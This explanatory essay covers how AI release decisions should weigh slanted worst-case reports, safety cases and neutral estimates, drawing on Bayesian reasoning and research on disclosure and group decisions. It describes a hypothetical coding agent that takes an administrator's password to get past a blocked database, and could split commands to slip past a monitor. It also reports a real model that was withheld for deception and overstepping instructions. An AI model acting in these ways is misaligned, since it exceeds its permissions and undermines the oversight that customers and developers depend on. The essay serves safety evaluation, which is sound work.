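# How AI release decisions should weigh assessments from teams told to argue the worst case

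## The three kinds of assessment behind a release decision

A release decision is an AI company's choice to withhold a model it has built, restrict it, or make it available inside or outside the company. The strongest models can write and run software, look for security flaws and help with laboratory work, so a wrong choice can hurt people who never used the model.

Most large developers make release decisions under a published policy. Anthropic issued the first such policy in 2023, and the research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Many of these policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model crosses the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably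 well-defended targets. It crosses the "Critical" threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. On September 1, 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it by August.

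The company's own executives usually make the release decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group of leaders makes a recommendation, senior leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the result. At Anthropic, under version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of a decision OpenAI had just made but argued that a private company should not have been the one making it.

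Whoever decides can err by releasing a dangerous model or by withholding a sound one. The first error can do enormous harm. OpenAI's framework exists to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The second error loses whatever good the model would have done, and possibly more. In the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial reason to find that argument persuasive, but the argument could still be correct.

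The two errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing if a company releases a dangerous model, but almost nothing to go on if it withholds a sound one. Jackson was writing about OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Jackson's summary of Jain's account, it did poorly on alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), being more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its instructions while pursuing a task. That sounds like a good reason to withhold it, but the tests were OpenAI's own, and the public has no track record to compare them with while the model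 stays inside the company.

### One model, three documents

Brindle is a hypothetical coding agent that its developer wants to sell to businesses. A customer describes a job in plain English, and Brindle writes, runs and corrects programs on the customer's own computers, sometimes for hours. The people deciding whether to release it receive three documents.

The first assessment comes from a worst-case team, which is told to find or argue for the most dangerous credible interpretation of a model's behavior. The team reports that when Brindle was blocked from a database it needed for a task, it found an administrator's password in a settings file and used it. The team says the same habit could expose thousands of private records at a hospital or bank, and it recommends against release.

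The second is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Brindle's developer argues that businesses can safely use it for ordinary programming because a separate monitoring program reads every command before it runs and stops the suspicious ones. As evidence, the developer planted 100 forbidden commands, and the monitor stopped 97. A critic might reply that the planted commands are cruder than any Brindle would produce. Safety engineers call this a defeater, meaning a specific doubt that would break a step in the case if true.

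The third document is a neutral estimate. Its writers had no side to support and had to give their best judgement, including how uncertain they were. They ran Brindle without the monitor on 2,000 ordinary programming tasks, and in 6 of them it used a password it had no permission to use. They estimate a rate of 0.3% and would not be surprised by a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 0.7%.

All three assessments can be accurate at once, so they need not be treated as competing votes. Brindle did take the password, it does so in about three of every thousand tasks, and the monitor stops most of what it is shown. If the monitor handles Brindle's own commands as well as it handled the planted ones, the last two findings imply that about 9 tasks in 100,000 would involve password misuse that nobody stopped, or 90 a day at a million tasks a day. Whether 90 is tolerable depends on what the passwords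 open, which the worst-case team thought hardest about. A team told to look for trouble would also question the assumption that the monitor handles both kinds of command equally well.

The term *risk report* can cause confusion. It means a developer's published account of the risk its models pose. A developer writing a risk report, unlike one writing a safety case, need not argue that the model met a preset level of safety. Anthropic has committed to describing the remaining risk in its risk reports and explaining whether the benefits justify it, so it can concede that the risk is considerable.

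The other term is *red team*, which means people who attack a system or a plan to find its failures. Some red teams also argue against release, but many do not. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) a team that attacks a model with prompts to see whether it will produce harmful content, and may then fix the weaknesses it found. This work is closer to quality control than to arguing a case against release. The older practice was broader. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, recounts how military and security red teams used outsider and contrarian thinking to question an organisation's routines as well as its equipment. The paper also points out that people who test AI use the word "adversarial" loosely, sometimes for imitating a malicious attacker and sometimes for any test under extreme or unexpected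 conditions. Neither use implies that a team was told to argue one side. Few review teams at AI companies have been told to do so, so it is worth asking what instructions each team had.

### Three things called "worst case"

People use the phrase "worst case" for at least three different products, and a single document may contain all of them a paragraph apart.

A *demonstrated failure* is something the model did. Brindle used the password, and there is a log. The team's instructions matter very little to whether this happened. A reader can ask for the log, repeat the test and check that the set-up was fair (did the testers leave the password in plain view, or tell Brindle to finish the job at any cost?). If the record holds up, it would be a mistake to discount the failure because the team was looking for trouble. But the log doesn't show how often the failure will happen. If a team tries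 400 variations and reports the one that worked, the reader knows that the failure is possible but not whether it will happen daily or once a decade. For the same reason, counting failures is a poor way to compare models. Ofcom contrasts red teaming with benchmark tests, which put the same prompts to every model. Red teamers tailor their attacks to each model, so their results are hard to compare. If testers find thirty failures in one model and three in the next, the first team may just have been more persistent.

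An *argument* is a claim about what the model might do, with reasons. Suppose the worst-case team writes that Brindle could learn to split a forbidden command into harmless-looking pieces that the monitor would pass one at a time. Nobody has seen this happen, so there is no log to check, and the reader has to judge each step of the reasoning: whether Brindle can tell that a monitor is there, whether splitting a command would get past it, and whether Brindle would have any reason to try. Who wrote the argument doesn't affect whether a step is sound, but it can affect what gets left out. A team told to argue for danger has no duty to mention that the monitor also reads whole sessions afterwards, and a developer arguing for safety has little incentive to mention that it reads them a day late. So an argument from one side needs a reply from someone who knows the material and wants to refute the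 argument, or at least a reader who asks what is missing.

An *upper bound* is a claim about the most a model can do. Brindle's testers might report that, with the best tools they could find and a week of expert help, the model never broke into a well-defended server, and conclude that no customer will get it to do so either. Testers must push the model as hard as they can to get such a result, but its purpose is to reassure, which is the opposite of what most people expect from a "worst case". An upper bound is also the most fragile of the three kinds of assessment because it depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. A half-hearted test underestimates what the model can do and so makes it look safer than it is.

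OpenAI's testers aim to approximate everything that the adversary in question could extract from a model. They use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Even so, the company regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since outsiders may later find better methods. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, admitted that some of its evaluations before October 2024 had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult"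 and took more subjective judgement than it liked. A reader judging an upper bound therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried and how much margin they left. In this case, an instruction to find the worst helps the reader, because a failure to make Brindle break into the server is stronger evidence when the testers badly wanted to succeed than when they hoped to find nothing.

### Where a slant comes from

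In a slanted assessment, the authors have been told or paid to support one side, and the reader knows it. Being told and being paid should be considered separately.

Slant by instruction occurs when someone tells the assessors which side to argue. The worst-case team may privately think Brindle is fine. The oldest version of the role is the devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a proposal whatever their own view. Its counterpart is authentic dissent, disagreement from someone who holds the view they argue. The two might say the same words in a meeting, but the listener should still learn different things from them. When an engineer who has worked on Brindle for a year says unprompted that it shouldn't ship, their belief is itself some evidence, whereas a devil's advocate's objection can provide evidence only through its content.

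Slant by interest can arise without any instruction, when the authors or their employer gain if one conclusion wins. A developer earns money from models it releases, and the employees who write its safety cases and risk reports know this. Anthropic promises that its risk reports will be "direct, candid, and informative" and that it will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. That may well be sincere, but the same company drafts the report, approves it and sells the model. Interests can also pull towards alarm, since a firm that sells safety testing does better when customers are frightened. Slant by interest is probably harder to correct for than slant by instruction. An instruction is written down somewhere, so a reader can look it up. A reader can usually guess which way an interest pulls, but nobody can measure how strongly, and the authors may not notice its effects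 on themselves.

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic recommended that a developer whose models reach certain thresholds "should make a strong argument" that those models will not lead to catastrophe. In such a safety case, the party with the most to gain argues for one side. Anthropic recognized this problem and suggested that third parties should ideally determine whether such arguments are adequate.

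An independent reviewer asked for an honest opinion is meant to have neither slant. Under Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports, neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals also may not have close personal relationships with its staff. The reviewer should not be a group whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewer has to assess how strong the reasoning is and say where they disagree. If the review is devastating, it would be a mistake to treat it like the output of the worst-case team, because the reviewer was free to write that everything was in order.

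In the Brindle case, the people making the release decision have three documents: the worst-case team's assessment, the developer's assessment and a neutral estimate. They know that the worst-case team was told to find danger and that the developer wants to sell. They have to decide whether to discount those two assessments for their slant, keep them separate from the neutral estimate, or use them in some other way.

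The argument for discounting is that a team required to produce an alarming report will produce one even about a safe model. Statisticians express this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the mere arrival of an alarming report, the ratio is close to 1, so it should barely change anyone's mind. But the report also contains a log of Brindle using a stolen password, which the team would have been much less likely to obtain from a safe model. A flat discount on the whole report would treat the log and the alarmed tone alike. Keeping the report separate from the other assessments preserves the log, but someone eventually has to weigh them together to decide whether to release the model. Discounting the team's work too heavily risks the first error, putting a dangerous model on sale, while taking it at face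 value risks the second, holding back a safe model, which the deciders may never discover they have done.

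## What evidence shows when the team was told what to look for

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use in its odds form. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. To revise the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

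With a slanted assessment, the hard part is deciding what the evidence is. The worst-case team writes that Brindle used an administrator's password without permission. It is natural to ask how much likelier a dangerous model is than a safe one to do that. But the reader has learned something else too, which is that a team with orders to find danger searched for a while and chose to put this in its report. Both probabilities in the ratio have to allow for those orders:

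*likelihood ratio = P(this report | serious flaw, these instructions) ÷ P(this report | no serious flaw, these instructions)*

P(A | B) is the probability of A if B holds. The two probabilities already include the bias, so there is no need to subtract anything further for it.

### How much an alarm is worth

As an illustration, suppose the people deciding whether to release Brindle put the chance of a serious flaw at 10% before seeing any assessment. They think the worst-case team raises an alarm for 95% of flawed models and, because its instructions push it to report something, for 60% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, so an alarm raises the chance of a serious flaw only from 10% to about 15%.

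Of 1,000 models like Brindle, 100 would be flawed and 900 sound. The team would raise an alarm about 95 of the flawed models and 540 of the sound ones, so only 95 of its 635 alarms would be right. It would find nothing in 5 flawed models and 360 sound ones, so when it finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 10% to about 1.4%.

Suppose that engineers outside the team, who weren't told to find anything, repeat the password test and get the same result. The team may raise alarms about many sound models, but few of those alarms will rest on a failure that other people can repeat. If 5% of sound models and 95% of flawed ones would yield such a finding, the ratio is 19, and the chance of a serious flaw rises to about 68%. This ratio replaces the earlier 1.6, because multiplying by both would count the same finding twice. The 95% figure assumes that every correct alarm survives repetition,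 which is a bit generous, but if only 70 of the 95 survived, the chance would still be 61%.

For comparison, take a neutral test that catches 60% of flawed models and gives a false alarm on 5% of sound ones.

| Result | Flawed models with this result (of 100) | Sound models with this result (of 900) | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case team raises an alarm | 95 | 540 | 15% |
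| Worst-case team finds nothing | 5 | 360 | 1.4% |
| Others reproduce the team's finding | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Neutral test raises an alarm | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Neutral test finds nothing | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

On these numbers, telling a team to argue the worst case makes its alarms much weaker evidence than alarms from the neutral test, but makes its all-clears stronger evidence. Discounting all of the team's findings equally for slant would therefore be a mistake.

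The result depends heavily on the 60% false alarm rate. If the team gave false alarms on only 20% of sound models, an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw to about 35%. At 90%, an alarm would barely raise it. A company could estimate the rate by giving the team models it already has good reason to think sound, or by recording past alarms and whether they proved correct. The record will have gaps where the company withheld the model.

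The value of an all-clear depends on the team catching 95% of flawed models. If a weaker team with the same instructions caught only 65% and still flagged 60% of sound models, its all-clear would lower the chance of a flaw only from 10% to just under 9%, and its alarm would barely raise it.

Reproduction can also repeat the team's mistakes. If the engineers copy a set-up that left the password in plain view, they will get the same misleading result. In that case, more than 5% of sound models would fail the test. Reproduction also confirms only that the failure happens, so someone still has to judge whether it is a serious flaw.

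### How hard the team looked

A team can find a dramatic failure because the model is dangerous or because the team made many attempts. If a model fails once per 1,000 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, a team that makes 2,000 attempts has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.999^2,000) of seeing at least one failure. With 100 attempts, the chance is less than 10%.

Suppose a seriously flawed model fails on average once in 100 attempts and a tolerable one fails once in 1,000. After 100 attempts, the flawed model has a 63% chance of having failed at least once and the tolerable one has a 9.5% chance, so learning that a model failed multiplies the odds that it is seriously flawed by between 6 and 7. After 2,000 attempts, the flawed model has almost certainly failed and the tolerable one probably has too, so the same news multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. The log of the failure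 looks the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the log can't tell which multiplier to use.

It helps a great deal if the team reports how many times the model failed. A tolerable model would fail exactly twice in 2,000 attempts about 27% of the time. A flawed one would be expected to fail about 20 times, and the chance of it failing exactly twice is less than one in a million. A report that the team made the model steal a password is therefore alarming on its own, but if the report adds that this happened twice in 2,000 attempts, it is strong evidence that the model is tolerable. A team told to argue for danger has every reason to leave out these numbers, so whoever commissions the work should require them.

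Whether a search finds a failure also depends on how many attempts the team makes. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts will get through 100 attempts without a failure about 90% of the time, but through 5,000 less than 1% of the time.

Developers can exploit the same arithmetic. If a developer runs ten independent tests on a bad model, and each has a 5% chance of giving it a good score, the developer has a 40% chance of getting at least one good score to publish.

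Real attempts are rarely independent. Two thousand rewordings of one trick may amount to only a few dozen independent attempts. A tester who learns from each try will also find failures faster than the formula predicts. A useful record would include the raw number of attempts, how many different approaches the team tried, what tools it used and how long it spent.

### The same true statement from different speakers

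Hiding the number of attempts is one case of a wider problem, which the AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* using a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. If boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, and the arguer points out that this box has one, that is real evidence. But with enough signs to choose from, the arguer could convince a naive listener of anything.

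A simpler example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Three possible rules give very different answers:

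- The speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results. Each head doubles the odds, and the chance is 89%.
- The speaker reports every head and no tails. The other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is 6%.
- The speaker reports three heads, chosen at random, whenever there are at least three. The listener learns only that heads came up three times or more, and the chance is 59%.

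A reader could discount a known arguer's claim in advance, as one commenter on the post roughly proposed. Another replied that if lightning killed the arguer right after the opening sentence, the listener should still think the box about as likely as before to hold the diamond, so the arguer's appearance alone shouldn't lower the estimate. In Yudkowsky's account, belief should rise as the arguer adds points and then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more to come. The end of a worst-case report can be informative for the same reason. If the team had three months and wanted to alarm its readers, but the report contains only two mild failures and a speculative scenario, readers should probably finish it less worried than when they started.

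Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments, because a blue stamp is still evidence when a salesman points it out.

### What a sceptical reader can recover

Economists have studied this problem formally since the early 1980s. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory it reviews into two approaches. In one, people can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, which economists call cheap talk, people make claims that the listener can't check.

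Under the first approach, a reader who assumes the worst about whatever is missing can always be right, even without a rival to expose the developer. Suppose Brindle's developer has run a test that scores its monitoring program from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent), and each score was equally likely beforehand. The developer can publish the score or keep quiet but can't forge it, and everyone knows it wants readers to think well of the monitor. If readers took silence to mean an average score, they would assume a 3, so a developer with a 4 or 5 would publish. Readers would then realise that silent developers have a 1, 2 or 3 and would assume a 2, so a developer with a 3 would publish too. Silence would then mean a 1 or a 2, and readers would assume 1.5, so a developer with a 2 would also publish. Only a developer with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, so readers are right to take silence as a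 1.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker may not need competition between interested parties to learn the truth if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which variables matter and knows what the parties want. If the decision maker lacks these advantages, competition generally isn't enough to make up for them, but it can help a lot when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

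People making release decisions often won't meet these conditions. An executive who has never heard of a test can't be suspicious when a report omits it. Even an expert can't always tell a hidden result from a test that nobody ran. Suppose half of all developers never ran the monitor test. Silence then comes both from these developers, whose monitors are average, and from developers hiding bad scores. The reader's best guess on hearing nothing is about 2.6, so developers with a 1 or a 2 can hide among the untested indefinitely. A company can prevent this by requiring the test, or at least a statement of whether anyone ran it.

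The worst-case team does better on the remaining condition, since its aim is written in its instructions. Its interests are also opposed to the developer's, at least on the question of release, so each has a motive to mention what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but he is much less hopeful about problems with many sides. The decision about Brindle probably has many sides. For example, neither party has an obvious motive to point out that restricting the model to a few customers would avoid most of the trouble.

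A party can also slant an assessment by choosing the test, before there are any results to withhold. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* reviews five reasons why a rational person might listen to someone openly trying to persuade them. One is that the persuader has committed in advance to a way of communicating. Suppose the worst-case team promises to publish whatever its test shows but gets to design the test, and the deciders withhold any model with at least an even chance of a serious flaw. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags all 100 flawed ones and 100 of the 900 sound ones. A flagged model then has exactly an even chance of being flawed, so the deciders withhold 200 models to stop 100 flawed ones. The team hasn't lied or left anything out. But if the deciders are indifferent between releasing and withholding a model with an even chance of a serious flaw, the test has left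 them no better off than if they had released everything.

### Claims that nobody can check

So far we have assumed that the speaker cannot lie about the facts. But much of a worst-case report consists of judgements, such as "we consider this model extremely dangerous", which readers cannot check against a log. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of message in a setting where the sender knows more than the receiver, the receiver acts on the message, and the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium (when neither can do better by changing strategy alone), the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

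A textbook version of the model shows why precise statements lose their value. Suppose Brindle's true danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the team always wants readers to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If the team gives an exact number, readers will subtract 10. The team will then add 20, readers will subtract 20, and so on until the number is meaningless. But if each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the readers' estimate and the one it wants, the team can still credibly make a cruder statement, either "below 30" or "above 30", which readers will take to mean about 15 or about 65. A team that knows the danger is exactly 30 would like readers to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to use a different cutoff.

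If the team wanted to exaggerate by 1 point, it could credibly use seven bands, but if it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, its reports would carry no information. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general finding that, if the two sides coordinate on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar. The band for low danger is narrower than the band for high danger, so the team's message is more precise when it is reassuring.

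The model is very simplified, and people at AI companies have reputations and consciences that its sender lacks. But it gives a reason not to rely on the adjectives in a worst-case report.

### Whether readers allow for what is missing

The optimistic results depend on a reader who thinks hard about omissions, and experiments suggest that many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. In theory, receivers should have treated silence as a bad sign, which would have made withholding pointless. Many weren't sceptical enough unless they had repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate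 on average.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed the strategic opponent. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and earned more for accuracy. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others only when needed to reach three. The participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

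In one task the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. Participants could work out from the rule that the two hidden numbers were below 100 and so worth about 70 each, which makes the best estimate 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw the same numbers plus a 70 for each hidden one. Over all eight tasks, the 74 people who faced the selected numbers made roughly half the error they would have made by ignoring the hidden numbers, while the 38 people in the control group came very close to the correct answers.

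Participants were split around that average. Across three versions of the experiment, the typical answers of 60% of participants matched either a full correction for the hidden numbers or no correction at all. If release committees are similar, two members could read the same one-sided report and disagree sharply because only one of them has thought about what is missing. They might well attribute the disagreement to different attitudes to risk.

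Most of the people who failed to correct seem not to have thought of the hidden numbers. Enke found more neglect when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to infer. An on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. This is a laboratory result with a known selection rule, but it suggests an easy precaution, which is to list what the team tried and left out prominently beside its findings.

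Experience may help less. Enke gave 75 other participants six practice tasks, with the right answers after each round, and saw no sign that they improved. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Jin and colleagues, who found the lack of scepticism when participants did not get repeated feedback. Perhaps six tasks were too few. People who make release decisions are worse placed to learn from experience than the participants in either study, because they make few of these decisions and get almost no feedback on the models they withhold.

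### Whether it helps to announce the slant

Enke's participants had a rule about which numbers they would see, but a reader of a worst-case report usually has only a label, such as "this team's job is to argue for danger". The closest experiments concern conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally don't discount advice from biased advisers as much as they should, even after the advisers disclose the conflict. It also found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate, and may want to exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* describes one of the group's experiments, in which 146 Carnegie Mellon students acted as advisers or estimators and had to value the cash in six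 jars. Moore told the outlet that participants "felt less responsibility to provide unbiased advice, not more."

The same researchers looked at both mechanisms again in two of the studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). The replication archive FORRT lists one direct replication of the paper, by Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. Like the original researchers, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made recipients discount the advice more or made their estimates less accurate.

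Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results on disclosure disagree, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms can reduce its perverse effects. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point seems reasonable for medicine, where a doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe the advice.

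If Cain and Banker are right, disclosure may work unusually well for a worst-case team, because its slant is deliberate and everyone knows it. A developer who sincerely believes in a profitable model is more like the doctor with a conflict of interest, and readers are more likely to correct too little for the developer's slant. None of these studies tested teams assigned to argue a side, so this is an extrapolation.

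The team may still exaggerate, which would change the calculation for Brindle. If the team knows that readers will discount its alarms, it may lower its standard for raising one, and a false-alarm rate of 60% could rise towards 80%. At 80%, an alarm would lift the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to less than 12%. A team that reports to the same executives many times has a reason to hold back, since it will lose credibility through false alarms if anyone keeps count. But reputation alone may not be enough. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment with coin jars in which the advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse. They also suggest that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but a company's only worst-case team does not have to compete.

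## What assigned objectors do to a group's judgement

A careful reader working alone can, in principle, correct for a report's slant. But groups usually make release decisions, and a group may react to an objection in ways that have little to do with its value as evidence. Researchers have studied these reactions for more than fifty years, mostly by comparing small groups that include a devil's advocate with groups that don't.

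The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that from 1587 the Church had one advocate argue for each proposed saint and another, the devil's advocate, argue against, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it invited one of her fiercest real critics, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, to make the case against her. It heard his case and decided that the argument was irrelevant. Nemeth thinks that replacing an assigned objector with a sincere one was an improvement.

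### Better than what?

Much of the early research compared devil's advocacy, in which the objector only attacks the proposal, with dialectical inquiry, in which the objector also argues for an alternative. A devil's advocate would attack the plan to sell Brindle to businesses, while someone using dialectical inquiry might also argue for selling it only to customers who keep it away from live databases.

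Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both seem to work better than relying on an expert whose recommendation nobody contests. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise as showing that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both methods better than relying on an uncontested expert. This is a low bar, because a company that already lets its staff argue about a release wants to know whether an assigned objector adds anything to ordinary discussion.

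Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, two methods of organising conflict, with groups that simply tried to reach consensus. The groups with organised conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions, but the consensus groups were happier, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to work together again. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and organised conflict again led to better decisions.

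It is unclear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups working on a complex planning task, although their devil's advocate groups took longer to produce a plan. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years. The laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad points out that the organisations in the field studies had leaders, unlike the laboratory groups. Another possible reason for the difference is that a case study rarely shows what the same managers would have decided without the method.

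The reason assigned objectors help is also somewhat uncertain. Introducing a devil's advocate introduces a procedure in which the group has to state its proposal, hear the criticism and answer it. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, accept that devil's advocacy raises the quality of group decisions but warn that this procedure, rather than the dissent, could be responsible. If so, a company could get much of the benefit from a well-structured agenda.

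### Objectors who mean it

In 1998 Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began testing whether it matters if the objector is sincere. According to Spirituality & Health, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation for pain and suffering, from "$1 to $75,000" up to more than $525,000, and everyone favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others came from a script. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher sum. The arguments were the same whether participants believed that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

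Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held. This result is worrying for anyone who commissions a worst-case team, because it suggests that executives could read an assigned attack on a release, rehearse their replies and come out more confident than before.

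A second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), was designed to make the devil's advocate as convincing as possible. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the experimenters typing a prepared dissent. In one version, the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of the assigned one, or known to be the same. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after hearing the sincere dissenter than after hearing any of the devil's advocates. Results did not differ among the three devil's advocate versions.

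A sincere dissenter's belief is some evidence for the argument, but that can't fully explain these results. Participants knew that the last devil's advocate believed the argument too, which gave them the same evidence, yet being asked to play the role still seems to have removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part, because there is no point in trying to change an actor's mind. The role may also affect how hard the objector tries, which an experiment with a fixed script can't show. Business Standard's *Book Extract* points out that assigned advocates have done their job even if they let the majority refute them, so they often don't press hard.

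Neither of Nemeth's experiments measured whether people made better decisions. The injury case had no correct sum, and a longer list of solutions need not contain a better one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a task with a right answer. In this task, known as a hidden profile, the group has enough information to find the best option, but no member can find it alone.

In the experiment, groups of three students had to choose a pilot for an airline. One candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other three each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these points: three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. The students first chose a candidate individually, and the experimenters used these choices to form groups that agreed or disagreed.

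| Three-person groups | Number that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all preferred a wrong candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Surprisingly, the groups with disagreement did better even when nobody began with the right answer (second row). They talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 in the groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. A sincere objector who is wrong about Brindle could help in the same way if answering the objection prompts an engineer to mention that nobody reads the full record of each session until the next day.

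The evidence for the gap between 7% and 26% is weaker than the evidence for the gap between 26% and 62%. If disagreement made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the first about 4% of the time, and assignment to groups wasn't fully random. An earlier hidden-profile experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. Even with disagreement, almost three-quarters of the groups in the second row chose the wrong pilot.

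These groups had no devil's advocate. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested groups with one on a similar task and found that they made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The paper warned that the benefit might shrink when the right answer is harder to uncover.

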